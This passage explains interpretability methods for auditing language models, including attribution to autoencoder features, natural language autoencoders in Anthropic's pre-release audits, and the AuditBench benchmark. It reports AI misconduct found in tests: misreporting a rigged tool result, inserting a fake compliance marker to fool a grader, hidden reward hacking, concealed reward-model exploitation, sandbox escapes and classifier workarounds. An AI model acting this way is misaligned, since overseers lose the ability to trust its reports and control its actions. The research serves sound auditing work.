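Ranking by activity can miss features that cause a behaviour, and it requires a second model for comparison. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) use a single model and ask which features made a particular bad answer more likely.

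Let L be −ln P, where P is the probability of the answer. The ideal test would set one feature to its average level, leave everything else unchanged and measure how much L rises. That would take a separate run for each of two million features. The researchers approximate all the results at once with the gradient g, which describes how L responds to small changes in the activation. For a feature with direction d, the attribution at one token of the prompt is

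δ = −(g·d)((a − ā)·d),

where ā is the average activation over many prompts. The second factor measures how far the feature is above its usual level. The first measures how strongly it affects the answer, with a negative gradient meaning that more of the feature makes the answer likelier. A feature needs both to receive a high score.

The method then does the same for a good answer to the same prompt and subtracts the result. The prompt's activations are identical in both cases, so only the gradient differs. Here are three invented features.

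| Feature | Above average by | Gradient, bad answer | Gradient, good answer | δ, bad | δ, good | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal tone | 5 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Outrage | 2 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| Threats | 0 | −0.9 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Attribution ranks outrage first, with a score of 0.4, which means that setting this feature to its average level would multiply the bad answer's probability by about e^−0.4, or 0.67. Ranking by activity would instead put formal tone first, even though it helps both answers equally, and ranking by gradient would put threats first, despite that feature being no more active than usual.

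Dupre la Tour and Mossing averaged these differences over the prompt's tokens and over pairs of answers. They used 35 pairs from a model trained on false health information and 148 from a model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have. For each model, they compared the 100 features with the highest attribution to the 100 whose activity differed most from a well-behaved model's. The attribution list contained more features that could cause or suppress the behaviour, and their average effect was larger.

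The same feature ranked first for both misalignment and undesirable agreement, which had not been expected to share a cause. It was most active on emotional political argument, and its closest tokens included "outrage" and "unacceptable". Strengthening it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable agreement by 40%, more than any other feature on either list.

The approximation assumes that the gradient stays about the same as the feature returns to its average. If the feature is so strong that a small change makes no difference, the gradient and the attribution are both close to zero, even if removing the feature entirely would change the answer. Refinements include a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, the method used to make the horse heatmaps. Attribution graphs trace influence from one feature to another. The auditor must also already have examples of the bad behaviour.

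### Finding habits in preference data

A developer can also use features to examine training data before the model learns from it. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to Dolci, an open set of about 260,000 preference pairs. Training makes the model favour answers like the chosen ones over those like the rejected ones, so it can also learn any other traits the chosen answers tend to share.

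The researchers, from the interpretability company Goodfire, trained a sparse autoencoder on a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had not yet learned from the pairs. They grouped features that tend to be active together, and grouped pairs whose answers involve similar concepts. For each pair and group of features R, they calculated

u = (1/|R|) Σ (cᵢ − rᵢ),

where cᵢ is 1 if feature i appears in the chosen answer and rᵢ is 1 if it appears in the rejected one, and both are otherwise 0. If a group has four features, of which three appear only in the chosen answer and one appears in both, u is 0.75. They then subtracted the average u of all other pairs from the average within one group of pairs. This removes effects common to the whole data set, such as chosen answers being longer.

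The researchers trained the model on the pairs and compared its answers before and after training. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the groups of features changed (R² = 0.9). A second version, which predicted changes for particular kinds of prompt, had an R² of 0.58. Both the predictions and the outcomes used the same autoencoder, so these figures don't show whether its features are named correctly. Behavioural tests are better evidence for that.

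One prediction was that Dolci would weaken the model's safeguards, because many chosen answers complied with harmful requests. Standard safety tests confirmed this. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* explains that these examples often presented the request as fiction. The prompt-specific version found stranger habits:

- praising users who proposed nonsensical physics
- adding links on sensitive topics, almost all of them invented
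- recognising which benchmark a question came from
- writing fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish

Scores on general tests of flattery barely changed after training, so those tests would not have revealed the physics problem. Few developers would think to test for the fish stories.

Bhalla and colleagues then tried four ways to stop the model learning a habit. They filtered out the examples or tokens that taught it, or subtracted a penalty from the training reward, r′ = r − λs, where s measures how strongly an answer shows the habit. They also tried steering the model towards the habit during training, or adding a prompt requesting it, and removing the steering or prompt afterwards. In these last two methods, the steering or prompt already produces the habit, so training puts less pressure on the model to learn it.

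As a first check, the researchers planted a habit of mentioning goblins in 5% of the training prompts. The trained model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers on one set of tests, and all four methods reduced that share. The goblin direction had been computed from examples written to show the habit, so this check tested removal of a known habit, not discovery of an unknown one.

The unplanned habits were harder to remove. In models with 7 to 70 billion weights, the reward penalty was the only method that fairly consistently made models refuse more harmful requests without also refusing more harmless ones. Of the four prompt-specific habits, the best methods significantly reduced only the invented links, which were still more common than before training. Filtering out the fish stories did not fully work. The researchers found a larger group of similar stories in data from an earlier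 stage of training.

The theory behind these methods treats the reward as a sum of independent concepts, but real habits are often not independent. For example, when the researchers targeted bold text, the model also used fewer tables and emojis. Penalties and filters based on autoencoder features had fewer of these side effects but also reduced the targeted formatting less.

### Whether a feature's name can be trusted

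All these audits depend on someone reading a feature's name and deciding that it matters. OpenAI's paper calls the feature "toxic persona", but OpenAI's public summary calls it "misaligned persona", which is closer to a conclusion than a description. The language models that name features can also get them wrong. *DECODE* (2026) describes feature absorption, in which a feature seems to represent a concept but is inactive in some arbitrary cases, where a different feature is active instead. The examples that activate the feature most strongly would all fit its name, so examining them would not reveal the exceptions.

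An accurate description of when a feature is active may not show what the feature does. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* that clearly described features can have weak or unexpected effects. They also found that steering can work differently from one prompt to another, and can shift the model's behaviour in the wrong direction.

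Intervening on features offers a partial answer because it tests their effect directly. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated OpenAI's search on four open models with 7 to 27 billion weights. They picked about 30 features per model from those that had changed most, choosing mainly by name. Only 20% of these caused misalignment when strengthened, and a feature's place in the activity ranking did not predict its effect. The feature with the largest effect, a "harmful jailbreak persona" in Gemma 3 27B, made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice.

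A feature's name is still a reasonable guide to whether it should be tested, even though most features chosen by name have no effect. In three of the models, the researchers also steered 50 features drawn at random from those that had changed most. On average, these made 0.06% to 0.20% of answers misaligned, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the features chosen by name.

Strengthening a feature shows only that it can cause a behaviour. Weakening it in the misaligned model is a better test of whether it caused the behaviour there. In Qwen and Gemma 2, weakening the features that caused the most misalignment when strengthened did not consistently suppress it. OpenAI also notes that steering strongly enough to produce misalignment sometimes makes answers incoherent or causes them to stop abruptly.

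*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) offers different evidence for the persona explanation. It identifies the relevant directions before any misaligned model was trained and compares them with random directions as a control. This makes it less likely that "persona" is just a label chosen afterwards to fit the results.

It is less clear how often models adopt such personas by accident. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful features, and many of the documents they found were stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same material did.

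## Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release

Most of the language models described so far came from experiments in which researchers knew what they had trained the model to do. Anthropic has also examined the activations of its own commercial models before releasing them. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a safety report published in February 2026, lists three methods Anthropic tried: sparse autoencoder features, attribution graphs and activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about an activation).

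The auditors also used a newer method, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), on both Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, a later model that Anthropic at first shared only with selected partners because of cybersecurity concerns. An NLA turns an activation into a few short passages of English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) explain how it works in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

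### From activation to text and back

An NLA consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under audit. The verbalizer writes a description of an activation, which replaces a placeholder token in a fixed prompt asking for the description. The reconstructor tries to recover the original activation from the description alone. It keeps only the layers up to the one that the activation came from.

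Let h be the activation, z the description and R(z) the reconstructor's estimate of h. Training tries to minimise the loss

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖².

A sparse autoencoder has a similar goal but passes on a few feature scores, whereas an NLA passes on text of up to about 500 tokens. The audited model doesn't change during this training.

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

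FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and they are equally common. The average is (0.5, 0.5), and each activation has a squared distance of 0.5 from it. A reconstructor that always returned the average would have a loss of 0.5 and an FVE of 0. If it returned (0.6, 0.4) for the first activation and (0.4, 0.6) for the second, the loss would be 0.32 and the FVE 0.36. With (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), the FVE would be 0.64.

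Training has two stages. In the first, a warm start, the researchers cut texts off at random points and record the model's activation at each cut. They show the same cut-off texts to Claude Opus 4.5 and ask what a language model would be "thinking about" as it predicts the next words. Opus 4.5 never sees the activation, so its answers are guesses based on the text. The verbalizer learns to write these answers from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the answers. This stage brings the FVE to about 0.3 to 0.4. When the researchers skipped it in early experiments, some NLAs wrote garbled text even as their reconstructions improved.

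The second stage is reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes descriptions of each activation and receives a reward based on how well the reconstructor does with them:

r = −‖h − R(z)‖².

In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation and the program compares their rewards. If three descriptions lead to errors of 0.18, 0.30 and 0.42, training makes the first more likely and the third less likely. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions, and a penalty limits how much the verbalizer's writing changes. By the end of training, the FVE is between 0.6 and 0.8, and each doubling of training steps raises it by roughly the same amount.

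The reward doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable, so the two models could develop a private code. To test for one, the researchers shuffled the passages in each description, paraphrased them or translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, which suggests the reconstructor relies mainly on the ordinary meaning of the text. During training, the descriptions also became more informative on five tasks with known answers, although some gains were small. On one task, accuracy with the Opus 4.6 NLA rose from 83% to 86%.

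### Replies in Russian

An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one such conversation, the user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The mention of vodka probably didn't cause this, because the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian even at tokens before that word, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

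They then counted references to languages in the descriptions of five conversations where the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. The language of the reply appeared in the descriptions long before the reply began. Other foreign languages hardly appeared, so the NLA was not mentioning languages at random.

The descriptions presented the user as a non-native English speaker, though the prompt contained very little evidence for this. The researchers suspected that someone had translated training prompts into English but left the answers in the original language, which would have taught the model to look for faint signs of where a prompt came from. They searched the training data and found such examples.

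The method helped explain an accidental habit in one of the leading models of the time. Retraining the model without the faulty examples would test more strictly whether they were the whole cause. The NLA also had the advantage that the auditors did not need to ask it a question. With an activation oracle, they would have had little reason to ask whether the model represented the user as a Russian speaker, and the question itself might have biased the answer towards yes.

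The researchers also used the NLA to study "answer thrashing", in which Opus 4.6 kept answering a mathematics problem wrongly, for example with 48, even though its own calculations repeatedly gave 24. They had already suspected that the model had memorised problems with incorrect answers, and the NLA again helped them trace the behaviour to the training data.

### A tool result that the model ignored

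Anthropic's automated behavioural audit tests its models in large numbers of simulated situations. The audit showed that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored surprising tool outputs. In one test, a user gave the model an arithmetic problem and asked it to use a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy, despite instructions to report results accurately.

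According to the NLA's descriptions, the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool, and returned to that number when it wrote its reply. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers therefore concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive the user.

They checked this account with an attribution graph, a diagram of how features at different tokens contributed to one output. Its arrows show the estimated strength of each contribution. In a simple version, the strength is the feature's activity multiplied by a gradient, much as in the attribution of bad answers to features. If a feature for "ends in 91" has an activity of 4 and a gradient of 0.5 towards the answer 491, it contributes 2. A feature for "ends in 92" with an activity of 3 and a gradient of 0.3 towards 492 contributes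 0.9. The same calculation can then be repeated for each of these features to find the earlier ones that influenced it.

The real graph contained features for "ends in 91" at the tokens of the original problem, so the model had computed the answer before using the tool. Both this answer and the tool's result influenced the reply, but the earlier answer did so more strongly. The graph supports the NLA's account of where 491 came from. It can't show whether the model left out the discrepancy on purpose, so the conclusion about deception still depends on the NLA.

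### Unspoken reasoning about a grader

The auditors of Mythos Preview examined a training task in which the model was told not to use macros, small programs that automate steps. The model used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its code. Its written reasoning did not mention a grader. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* quotes the NLA's descriptions of the line as a "compliance marker to signal to potential checkers" and a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics".

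Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied this type of reasoning in a simpler experiment with Opus 4.6. The user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that gave a reward of 0.2 for even numbers. Without the formula, the model always gave an odd number. With it, the model almost always gave an even one, and its responses never mentioned the reward. The NLA's descriptions included statements that even numbers earned a reward and that the situation might be a test.

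To test whether this information affected the answer, the researchers edited the descriptions so that even numbers earned a penalty instead. They ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other. They then steered the model in the resulting direction at a single token, the last character of the tag around the formula. The model gave odd numbers much more often, and more often than when they added a random direction. The edit seems to have changed how the model represented the reward. It did not simply make the word "odd" more likely, since it did not mention odd numbers.

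In an earlier test of the same technique, Opus 4.6 completed a couplet about a carrot with the word "rabbit", and the NLA's descriptions mentioned rabbits before the model began the second line. When the researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse in the description and steered the model accordingly, it ended the line with "mouse" or "house" only about half the time, and some of the other lines made little sense.

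The experiment with odd numbers is good evidence that an NLA can identify unspoken information that affects an answer. However, the result depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce the model's behaviour through the public version of Opus 4.6. The experiment also used a different model and task from the macro case. Nobody edited the description of the "No_macro_used" line to see whether Mythos Preview would then omit the line, so the evidence that Mythos Preview meant to mislead a grader is weaker.

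### Awareness of being tested

One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer called Kyle after learning that he plans to replace it and is having an affair. In one run, Opus 4.6 decided not to, and its reasoning did not question whether the situation was real. But the NLA's descriptions included the sentence "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, the result is weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

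To measure how common this is, the researchers chose 50 random tokens from the model's replies in each conversation and had the NLA describe the activation at each one. A language model then checked whether any of the 50 descriptions showed awareness of a test, rather than just mentioning a subject or format that tests often use. It agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions.

The researchers applied this method to 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities. For comparison, they also applied it to 50 conversations from Anthropic's everyday internal use of its coding assistant. It flagged two of these (4%), both about designing evaluations, and the researchers treated that rate as a rough noise floor. The flagged share was above 5% on ten of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. Anthropic reports a share of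 16% on a test of destructive actions during coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. In real conversations on claude.ai, the share was under 1%.

Nobody can look up what the model really believed, so the researchers checked whether the measurement moved in the right direction when they changed the situation:

- **Steering.** They computed a direction from the difference between a prompt stating that the model was being tested and a similar prompt that didn't. Adding this direction raised the measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered it.
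- **More realistic prompts.** They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look like ordinary requests. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for example, became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, although some of the differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

These checks make it likely that the NLA detects something related to test awareness, but the percentages themselves mean little because they depend on how many tokens the NLA describes in each conversation. If each of 50 descriptions independently has a probability p of being flagged, the chance of flagging the conversation is 1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰. That chance is 4% when p is 0.08% and 26% when p is 0.6%. With 500 tokens per conversation instead of 50, a p of 0.08% would flag about a third of conversations.

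The noise floor is also uncertain. With two flagged conversations out of 50, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 14%, so a rate just above 5% on an evaluation is weak evidence. The low rate for claude.ai and the much higher one for SWE-bench are more convincing.

The method can also miss awareness of being tested that the model states openly. In the blackmail test, the model mentioned being tested more often than the NLA detected it. Such a remark takes up only a few of the thousands of tokens in a reply, so a random sample of 50 tokens will usually miss it. But sampling can't fully explain the gap, because the descriptions did not mention a test even at the tokens next to these remarks.

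Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons to prefer the NLA to asking the model afterwards whether it thought the conversation was a test, although asking would take fewer resources. The question might lead the model to notice clues it had missed before, and a deceptive model might lie. They accept that simple probes, like those described at the start, might also avoid both problems.

### A model trained to exploit its graders

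The researchers also tested the NLA on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden aim. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a network that scores answers in place of human raters. Haiku 3.5 was first trained on documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. The biases included a dislike of advice to see a doctor and the preference for recipes with chocolate that Diff Mining detected in a version of Llama. Further training taught Haiku 3.5 to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so.

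*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., 2025) describes a similar model made from Llama 3.3 70B. Before the last stage of training, an automated interviewer could get the model to admit that it was exploiting its reward model. The researchers then trained the model to prefer answers that concealed this aim over answers that revealed it, and confessions fell almost to zero. The model also exploited five biases that were described in its training data but that it had not been trained to exploit, so it had learned something more general than a set of specific behaviours.

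For the test on Haiku 3.5, an investigator agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 examined the model and wrote a report. To succeed, it had to find the common cause of the strange behaviour, which was that the model had learned about these biases and was exploiting them, and not just notice the chocolate. With an NLA and no training data, the agent succeeded in 12% to 15% of its attempts. Without the NLA, it succeeded in less than 3%, even with a sparse autoencoder. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate and ran the NLA on the reply, which produced descriptions of the behaviour as a known bias of reward models.

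An auditor could improve these odds by running the agent several times. If the attempts were independent, ten attempts would include at least one success 72% to 80% of the time. But the auditor would still have to recognise the correct report among about nine wrong ones.

When the agent could search all of the training data, the NLA raised its success rate further. When it could search only the early training data, which contained the invented documents, it did well without the NLA: it searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost immediately. With the full data, it tended to search the later training stages, where it expected to find the cause. The NLA mainly helped the agent connect the odd behaviours it found, and did not significantly increase the number it found.

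Two choices may have made the test easier for the NLA. The researchers read activations from a layer just before the middle of the network because earlier work on the same model had found a feature for reward-model bias there. An NLA trained on a later layer mentioned some of the individual biases but not reward models, and an auditor facing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. The researchers also changed the grading rules from an earlier version of the test to give more credit for evidence from activations, which they judged the old rules undervalued. That judgment is reasonable, but the change means the new results can't be compared directly with the old ones.

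The sparse autoencoder may not fail on every model either. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues applied one to their Llama version, without training it on the invented documents, and found a feature that was active both when the model exploited a bias and when it read about the Oxford study. The feature was also active on chemistry and other technical subjects, so an auditor might not have understood what it meant, though the researchers did not test this.

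### False statements in the descriptions

NLAs often confabulate. Given the couplet about the carrot, the Opus 4.6 NLA quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Given a text about historical records from Korea's Joseon dynasty, it named a chronicle that the text did not mention. The Decoder reports that about 64% of the NLA's claims about a text's general subject were true, but only 24% of its claims about specific details such as quotations or numbers.

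Anthropic's researchers therefore look for themes in the NLA's descriptions and give little weight to details. They trust a claim more if it recurs at several nearby tokens, and they try to confirm important findings with another method. To test whether recurring claims are more reliable, they ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims that recurred were more likely to be true.

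They also tried using the reconstructor to identify false claims. If a claim describes something in the activation, deleting it should make the reconstruction worse. On average, deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too unreliable to determine whether any single claim was true. With longer training, the share of false claims stayed about the same and the writing got worse.

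### An NLA trained on false descriptions

The warm start is an obvious possible cause, because the verbalizer learns from Claude's guesses what a description should look like. Another group of researchers used Anthropic's published code to test the warm start's influence on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They changed only the instructions for writing the guesses.

In one run, the researchers told Claude to write false statements related to each text. For an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the art came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. After training, Claude Opus 4.8 judged the NLAs' claims about 1,000 new texts.

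| | Ordinary guesses | False guesses |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from false guesses reconstructed activations almost as well as the other, although less than 1% of its claims were true. A good reconstruction is therefore not evidence that the description is accurate. The Opus 4.6 NLA had a lower FVE (0.61) than either Qwen version, but far more of its claims were true.

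There are two likely explanations. Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when told to make up everything else, and the last word may carry much of the information the reconstructor needs. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of Claude's ordinary guesses, which describes the end of the text, reached an FVE of 0.67. The false statements may also follow a pattern. If texts about weaving usually lead to claims about fishing villages, the reconstructor can learn that fishing villages mean weaving. Paraphrasing or translating the description would preserve this pattern, so Anthropic's tests for a private code would probably miss it.

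Other runs were more encouraging. When Claude ended every guess with a statement that Carthage must be destroyed, reinforcement learning removed the sentence in fewer than 100 steps of a 780-step run. When Claude worked a love of Carthage into its guesses, the share of descriptions mentioning the city fell to 9% after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200. Training seems to remove material that doesn't help the reconstructor, but it can keep a falsehood if it helps with reconstruction.

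The experiment used a small, fairly old model and a fifth of the documents that Anthropic had used for the same model. Most of the ordinary Qwen NLA's claims were also false, so the results may exaggerate the problem for Opus 4.6. These results do not undermine the discovery of the faulty translations, since the researchers found those in the data itself, but they matter more for findings that nobody has confirmed in another way.

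### What Anthropic's checks leave open

All the accuracy figures concern claims about the text, because a reader can check those. There is no text to check for a claim that the model intends to mislead a grader, and no published figure shows whether such claims are more or less reliable than claims about the text.

Repetition is a limited safeguard for these claims, because activations at neighbouring tokens have a lot in common and the verbalizer could make the same mistake about all of them. The verbalizer is also a capable language model, so it might draw conclusions that were never in the activation. A person who saw a macro next to the line "No_macro_used=True" would suspect a trick without knowing anything about the model's activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that this kind of guesswork is limited because the verbalizer receives only one activation, not the whole conversation.

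Confirming an NLA's findings with another method doesn't reveal what the NLA missed. An NLA might be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger of a backdoor. It also reads only one layer and generates about 500 tokens for each activation. Anthropic's researchers consider it impractical to describe every token of a conversation longer than about 10,000 tokens, so they have to choose which parts to read. Training an NLA also takes a lot of computation. For Gemma 3 27B, which is much smaller than the leading models, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors.

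### How the audits affected release decisions

Reading activations is a small part of what Anthropic does before a release. The system card for Mythos Preview has a section on white-box analyses. *White-Box Interpretability*, an independent summary of that card, describes a program that automatically searched training transcripts and experiments with directions representing emotions. Steering the model towards positive emotions made destructive actions more common, and steering it towards negative emotions made them less common.

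Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is more than 200 pages long. About four of those pages cover white-box analyses, in a section on how far readers can rely on the rest of the alignment assessment. The other evidence includes the automated behavioural audit, a review of the training data and monitoring of how Anthropic's staff used the model. Fable and Mythos have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards, so a single audit of the weights covers both.

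In this card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, not anything in the activations. Monitoring had also caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. Anthropic released the model after judging that it was trying to finish users' tasks and had no aims of its own.

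According to the same card, Mythos 5.1 was among the best models Anthropic had tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at carrying out side tasks undetected. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. If so, auditors will learn less from reading what such models write, which is a reason to keep developing white-box methods.

As part of a larger argument about risk, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that the alignment assessment makes severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment unlikely. The report also lists a limitation: awareness of being tested may be more common than the company believes. A reliable NLA would be most useful for addressing this limitation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues planned to include their measurement of unspoken awareness in future audits.

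Three weeks after the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 again rated the risk from misalignment as low. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the alignment tests now included longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations based on real incidents. The model had the best results so far on the automated behavioural audit. One outside evaluator, the non-profit METR (2026), had ten working days of access through Anthropic's API. It studied whether the model would speed up AI research and did not try to assess its alignment.

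Awareness of testing became a larger problem with Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), these models more often expressed suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. It rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low, based on interpretability research, monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and outside testing.

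Anthropic ran more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. Most of the tasks could not be solved without escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the tasks, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. The improvement may be real, but a model that more often suspects it is being tested might behave better only during tests. Measuring unspoken awareness of testing on the same tasks could help separate these explanations.

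The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, criticises how Anthropic uses such evidence to make decisions. For each new model, the company starts from its previous risk argument and considers what has changed. For Mythos 5.2, it accepted that the model's greater abilities weakened several claims, including one based on the alignment assessment, but judged the remaining evidence more than sufficient. Mowshowitz tentatively agrees that the risk is still low, but he worries that a company could dismiss many small changes one at a time and keep relying on an argument that no longer holds.

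## Audit tools tested on planted and on natural behaviours

Case studies like Anthropic's can't show how often tools for reading activations are right, because nobody can check whether Claude Mythos Preview really meant to mislead a grader. Two studies from 2026 tested such tools on questions with known answers by comparing agents with and without them. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues planted behaviours in language models and had an agent look for them. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied odd behaviours that nobody had planted and used edited prompts to find their causes, a method called CHIVE. In AuditBench, agents that could read activations did a little better on the easiest models and worse on the hardest. In CHIVE, reading activations did not help.

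### Training 56 models to keep a secret

The AuditBench models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B that play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some of these behaviours, such as flattery and self-promotion, appear in ordinary replies, while others appear only in particular contexts. For example, one model favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, one gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, and one "solves" impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into the code.

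The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained one version of the model on 3,000 conversations in which PRISM-4 showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the other on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. These documents described the behaviour without demonstrating it.

According to Sheshadri and colleagues, models trained on conversations then confessed what they had learned on about 9% of test prompts, and models trained on documents on about 51%. A model with a real hidden aim might not confess so readily, so the researchers added a second round of training. They collected prompts that had made a stand-in model confess, and had a language model rewrite the confessions so that they revealed nothing. They trained half of the AuditBench models only to imitate the rewritten answers. They trained the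 other half with KTO, a method that uses both good and bad examples, to avoid the original confessions as well. KTO brought the confession rates down to about 1% and 2% respectively. AuditBench has 56 models, one for each combination of the 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of training against confession.

A later check suggests that some planted behaviours are weak. The researchers also released versions based on the smaller Qwen3 14B, and *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested 13 of these before using them. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to bring it out, and clearly more often than the original Qwen. Only seven passed, so an auditor could fail on the other six because there was little to detect.

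### The investigator agent

The investigator agent is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly cheap model. It can always chat with the model under audit, set its system prompt and hold long conversations with it. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent must name ten behaviours the model might be hiding. A language model then checks whether any of the ten matches the planted one. The agent audited each model 16 times with each set of tools, for a total of 896 audits per set.

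They compared 13 sets. One was chat alone, and each of the others added a single tool. The black-box tools were these:

- Prefilling forces the model's reply to begin with words that the agent chooses, such as the start of a confession.
- User sampling makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own.
- Text completion gives the model plain text to continue, without the format of a chat.
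- Petri, an automated auditor, holds conversations with the model in advance, and the agent can read the 50 most worrying or bizarre.

The first three also came in "scaffolded" versions, in which a helper model wrote up to 100 varied inputs, ran them all on the model under audit and gave the agent the results. The agent could give the helper a hint about what to try.

The white-box tools were sparse autoencoder features, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. One kind pushed the model towards honesty, and the other towards its state when prefilled with a confession.

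### How an activation oracle works

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, describe how to build a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. The auditor runs the suspect model on a prompt and records an activation v. The oracle receives a prompt with a placeholder token and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?". Early in the oracle's own calculation, a program adds v to the activation h at the placeholder, after scaling it to the same length as h:

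h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

If h is (3, 4), its length is 5. An activation v of (0, 2) has length 2, so the program scales it to (0, 5) and adds it to h, giving (3, 9). The scaling lets the oracle accept activations of any size.

The oracle starts as a copy of the model under audit and learns from about a million examples. These include questions about the system prompt behind a conversation, yes-or-no questions about a text, and questions about which tokens come before or after the activation. The training uses only the original model, but auditors can apply the finished oracle to fine-tuned versions of it. Training the oracle for Llama 3.3 70B took 90 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

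The researchers tested oracles on models with secrets. Twenty of these models gave hints about a secret word without ever saying it, as in the game Taboo. The oracles named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. On models that followed hidden instructions, the corresponding scores were 59% and 52%. However, a black-box method did better than the oracles on one of the three kinds of secret.

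An activation oracle can answer correctly without finding anything hidden. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that. Such an answer would add nothing for an auditor who already has the text.

### What the tools added

With chat alone, the agent found the planted behaviour in 35.5% of its audits.

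| Tool added to chat | Success |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

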